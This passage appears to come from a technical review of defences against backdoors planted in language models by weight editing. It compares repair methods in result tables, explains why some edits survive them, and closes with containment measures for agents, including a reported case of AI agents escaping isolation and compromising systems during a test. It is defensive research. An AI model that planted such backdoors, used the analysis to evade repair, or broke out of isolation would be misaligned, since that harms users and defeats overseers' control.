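If the edit is more than twice as large as $s$, one piece of the edited matrix must be larger than all the others. The larger the edit, the more closely that piece resembles it. A smaller edit can mix with several of the original pieces, and the defender then has to remove more pieces and loses more of the original matrix.

Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits per model and smaller numbers of MEMIT edits. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token after the reversal matched the original model's. The table shows the best result for each model. MEMIT changes several matrices, and they removed the same number of pieces from each.

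| Editing method | Model | Pieces removed | Original answer returned | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 56 | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 54.9% | 6.1% |

In one example, an edit made GPT2-XL give Glasgow as the location of the Greek army's headquarters, and the reversal restored the answer Athens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal failed to remove an edit that named Nissan as the maker of a BMW.

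The method removes the planted answer more often than it restores the original one. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, the planted answer remained in only 6.1% of cases, but in about 39% the model gave an answer that was neither the planted one nor the original. Such an answer can still be correct. For example, after one ROME edit was reversed, GPT2-XL produced "footballer" where the original model had produced "soccer player".

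AlphaEdit's changes were much harder to isolate. The best reversal rate was 81% on GPT2-XL, after removing 475 pieces from each edited matrix, and 64% on Llama-3-8B, after removing 2,162. Each Llama matrix has only 4,096 pieces, so the defender would be discarding more than half of every edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did about as well on six general tests after the reversal as before it, but that was for ROME edits with 15 pieces removed, which is weak evidence of what removing thousands would do.

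A defender would also have to choose how many pieces to remove without knowing the right answers, whereas the table uses the number that worked best in hindsight. The choice matters little for ROME, because the results barely change after about ten pieces, but it matters a great deal for MEND, which uses a second network to compute the edit. On GPT-J, removing one piece from each matrix edited by MEND restored the original answer in 71% of cases, but removing two restored it in only 11%.

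All of these tests used edited facts. A backdoor made with one large rank-one update should be vulnerable in the same way, because the calculation is the same whether the edit's key comes from a person's name or a trigger word. BadEdit would probably be harder to reverse, since it makes many updates to each of three matrices. SteerEdit might be harder still if its projection hides the edit as AlphaEdit's does.

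### Are edits "difficult to revert"?

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing in EditRisk-Bench that changes to a model's parameters are "difficult to revert without access to original model states". They did not test any way of reversing weight edits, so this is not experimental evidence against the reversal rate of 94%. Their reversal experiments used further prompting to cancel in-context edits, which put a false fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. This worked some of the time, and the results were unstable.

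The two papers' experimental results therefore don't conflict. Mao and colleagues' statement is too strong if "revert" means getting the old answer back after a single ROME edit, at least on the older models. It is more accurate for MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, where the best method restored only about half of the answers. It is also correct if "revert" means recovering the original weights, because the rebuilt matrix lacks some of what the original contained.

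### Repair by further training

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which requires neither the trigger nor a reference model. However, BadEdit's and MEGen's backdoors mostly survived fine-tuning, probably because the keys produced by the clean data barely overlapped with the trigger's key.

A defender who knows the trigger can create that overlap on purpose by inserting the trigger into ordinary prompts and training the model to answer them normally, a method called overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). The training keys then resemble the trigger's, so each training step should act directly on the backdoor.

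Three other methods try to do better than clean fine-tuning without knowing the trigger:

- BEEAR searches for small changes to the model's internal vectors that produce unwanted responses. It then trains the model to respond safely even when those changes are present. The defender has to specify what counts as unwanted.
- CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps the direction of its internal vector similar from one layer to the next. The idea is that a backdoor disturbs this consistency.
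- BD-VAX builds several backdoored variants of the model and compares their weights to find the components that backdoors tend to use. It suppresses those components in the suspect model and then fine-tunes it.

BEEAR looks promising against edits that switch off refusals. SteerEdit adds a fixed direction to the internal vector, and BEEAR's search for a change that causes compliance might find something close to that direction. CROW could in principle react to the new vector that an edit adds at one layer, but the edit would rarely add that vector on clean training text. BD-VAX depends on its variants resembling the real backdoor, so a defender worried about editing might need to build some of the variants by editing. These are guesses based on how the methods work.

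### What BackdoorLLM found

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The researchers had trained five backdoors into the model for each of two goals, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (jailbreaking). The CleanGen defence leaves the weights alone and uses a second, trusted model to replace suspicious tokens as the suspect model writes. The table gives averages over the five backdoors for each goal. Higher perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting text.

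| Defence | Refusal: ASR | Refusal: perplexity | Jailbreaking: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 7.7 | 96.1% (probably 84.2%) |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 7.7 | 83.8% |
| Quantisation | 81.5% | 7.6 | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 11.9 | 85.7% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 7.7 | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 7.7 | 42.2% |

The published starting rate for jailbreaking, 96.1%, looks like a copying error. The five figures it is based on are identical to the paper's figures for sentiment classification, while its main results give a jailbreaking average of 84.2%. Compared with a starting rate of 84.2%, every defence in the table except CleanGen had essentially no effect on jailbreaking. This is a concern for anyone defending against JailbreakEdit or DualEdit, which also aim to jailbreak the model.

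Li, Huang and colleagues also ran BadEdit but tested no defences against it, because they found no public implementations of defences for that kind of attack. A test on Llama-3-8B would also have had little backdoor to remove, since the edited model gave the attacker's label on 60.7% of film reviews with the trigger and 48.1% without it. They suggest that larger models resist editing because their parameters are more redundant. They also kept BadEdit's default settings, including the choice of layers, and an attacker who adapted these to the model might do better.

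### NEEDLE: removing a direction but keeping refusals

Kim and colleagues repair a model by editing it again. Their method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender already knows the trigger and how to insert it, perhaps from one of the recovery methods in the previous section. It needs no reference model and works in four steps:

1. Run the model with and without the trigger, and average its internal vectors over the replies. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a backdoor direction $b$ (after removing the part that lies along the ordinary average).
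2. Compare refused and compliant replies to harmful requests, and find four perpendicular directions linked to refusal. These form the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Change the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts so that they no longer write along $b$, while their output along the refusal directions stays the same.
4. Work upwards through the middle and late layers, recomputing the vectors after each one. Add a small correction to the MLP output matrix wherever earlier changes have shifted the refusal directions.

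The third step has a short formula. Let $u$ be the part of $b$ that is at right angles to all four refusal directions. The repaired matrix is

$$W^{(1)} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

Since $b^\top u = \|u\|^2$, multiplying by $b^\top$ gives zero, so no component along $b$ remains. Since $R^\top u = 0$, the output along the refusal directions doesn't change.

The formula implies that the method will work less well when the backdoor direction is close to the refusal directions, because the size of the change, $\|b^\top W\|/\|u\|$, grows as they get closer. If 90% of the squared length of $b$ lies in the span of the refusal directions, the change is about three times as large as it would be with no overlap.

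Protecting refusals was necessary. In one test, simply removing the backdoor direction raised the share of harmful replies by 14.0 percentage points, while NEEDLE, which protects refusals, raised it by 5.8.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They trained six backdoors into each model, with two triggers for each of three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a secret key into code. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. General ability is the relative change in test scores, and harmful replies are in percentage points.

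| Method | ASR: Gemma | ASR: Qwen | General ability: Gemma | General ability: Qwen | Harmful replies: Gemma | Harmful replies: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | | | | |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% | +1.4 | −2.4 |
| OSFT | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% | +19.8 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% | +6.5 | +1.4 |
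| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% | +4.0 | −3.7 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR on both models, and CROW came close only on Gemma, where it badly damaged the model. OSFT did better than its average suggests. It brought the ASR down to 1% or less for all eight backdoors that insulted users or refused requests, and beat NEEDLE on seven of them. Its average is high because it left the ASR of the four code backdoors at 84% to 91.5%, while NEEDLE reduced it to zero.

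OSFT may have failed to remove the code backdoors because of its training data. These backdoors activated only when the trigger appeared in a request for code, and Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts but trained OSFT on a general set of instructions. NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it has smaller side effects. When removing the refusal backdoors, OSFT raised harmful replies by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

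NEEDLE might work on an edit that inserts an insult or changes a label, since the trigger would still produce a consistent difference inside the model. It looks much less suitable for edits that switch off refusals, a goal none of the six backdoors had. SteerEdit's compliance direction comes from comparing answered and refused requests, so it probably lies close to the directions that NEEDLE protects. NEEDLE keeps the output along those directions the same for every input, including inputs with the trigger, so it could preserve the change it should remove.

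Lazarus's neurons are all in the last layer, and each pushes the output towards a different token of the command. NEEDLE removes only one direction per layer, so it could leave much of the command intact.

### Pruning inactive neurons

An older defence removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. It seems well suited to Lazarus, whose neurons are almost inactive without the trigger. It could also do little harm to the model's normal performance. When Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 carefully chosen dormant neurons in the last MLP layer of two unedited models, the models' predictions on ordinary text hardly changed.

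However, they did not test whether pruning removes the command. They call the edited neurons candidates for pruning but say this does not show that a given pruning rule would work. The last layer of their 8-billion-parameter model has more than 12,000 neurons, and many of the unedited ones are also dormant, so a defender who prunes 128 could miss some of the seven edited ones. An edited neuron may also appear more active than a dormant one if its long output column amplifies small activations. But the defender may not need to find all seven, because losing one token can be enough to break a command.

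Pruning should be less effective against a rank-one update, which spreads across the columns of many neurons. The update adds $r(w^\top k_*)$ to the output for the trigger's key, and the formula sets $w^\top k_* = 1$. If the defender removes a set $S$ of neurons, what remains is

$$r\left(1 - \sum_{n\in S} w_n k_{*n}\right)$$

For example, if the removed neurons account for a third of the sum, the edit keeps two thirds of its effect at that layer, which may be enough to change the answer.

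### Which tests used edited backdoors?

The table lists what a defender needs for each method and the kind of backdoor these studies tested it on. "None" means these studies contain no such test, though other researchers may have run one.

| Method | What the defender needs | Tests on edited backdoors | Tests on trained backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from smaller pieces | The location of the edit | None (edited facts only) | None |
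| Clean fine-tuning | Clean data | BadEdit and MEGen, which mostly survived | Worked on some |
| OSFT | The trigger | None | Removed most, but not code backdoors |
| BEEAR | A definition of unwanted replies | None | None |
| CROW | Clean data | None | Mixed results, sometimes with heavy damage |
| BD-VAX | Backdoored variants, clean data | None | Partial removal on average |
| Pruning | Clean data | None | Helped with refusal, not jailbreaking |
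| CleanGen | A second, trusted model | None | Best in BackdoorLLM |
| NEEDLE | The trigger | None | Lowest average ASR |

Clean fine-tuning is the only one of these defences with results on edited backdoors, and it is one of the weakest. A useful next experiment would install the same behaviour in two copies of the same model, one by training and the other by editing, and apply every defence to both. The edit should work well before any defence is applied, unlike BackdoorLLM's edit on Llama 3.

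### Containing a backdoor that may still be there

No repair method can assure a defender that the backdoor has gone, especially if nobody knows the trigger. The remaining option is to limit what the model can do. Zeng and colleagues recommend four measures for people who run agents:

- Keep passwords, sensitive files and production systems out of the agent's reach unless it needs them.
- Log its commands, file changes and network connections.
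- Require a person's approval before it runs generated commands, changes files or sends data outside.
- Treat a passed audit as evidence, not as a guarantee.

Restricting permissions is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it works even when nobody notices the attack. Blocking network access by default is particularly useful against Lazarus, whose short command needs to fetch a longer program. The restrictions must also be hard to bypass. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during a security test, with some safeguards disabled, and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.

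Logs and approvals depend more on people. A log can show what happened, but a single command can send a password to the attacker before anyone reads the log. The log should be stored where the agent's account cannot change it. A reviewer whose approval is required can block the command in time if they understand it, but someone who approves hundreds of routine commands a day may stop reading them carefully.

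These measures do little when the harm is in the model's output itself. If a bank's model approves a loan because the application contains a trigger, restricting the model's access to files will not help. The bank could instead send some applications to a second model with a different origin, or to a person, and investigate disagreements. If a backdoor switches off refusals, a separate filter on the model's replies could catch some of the harmful ones, even when nobody knows the trigger.

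Zeng and colleagues also want model-sharing sites and vendors to publish more about the models they distribute, with sites showing users where a checkpoint came from and whether anyone has audited it before they download it. They advise users to ask which base model a checkpoint started from and what has changed since, and not to treat popularity as a sign of safety. An attacker can lie about all of this, but naming a base model makes the lie riskier, because anyone can download that model and compare the weights.
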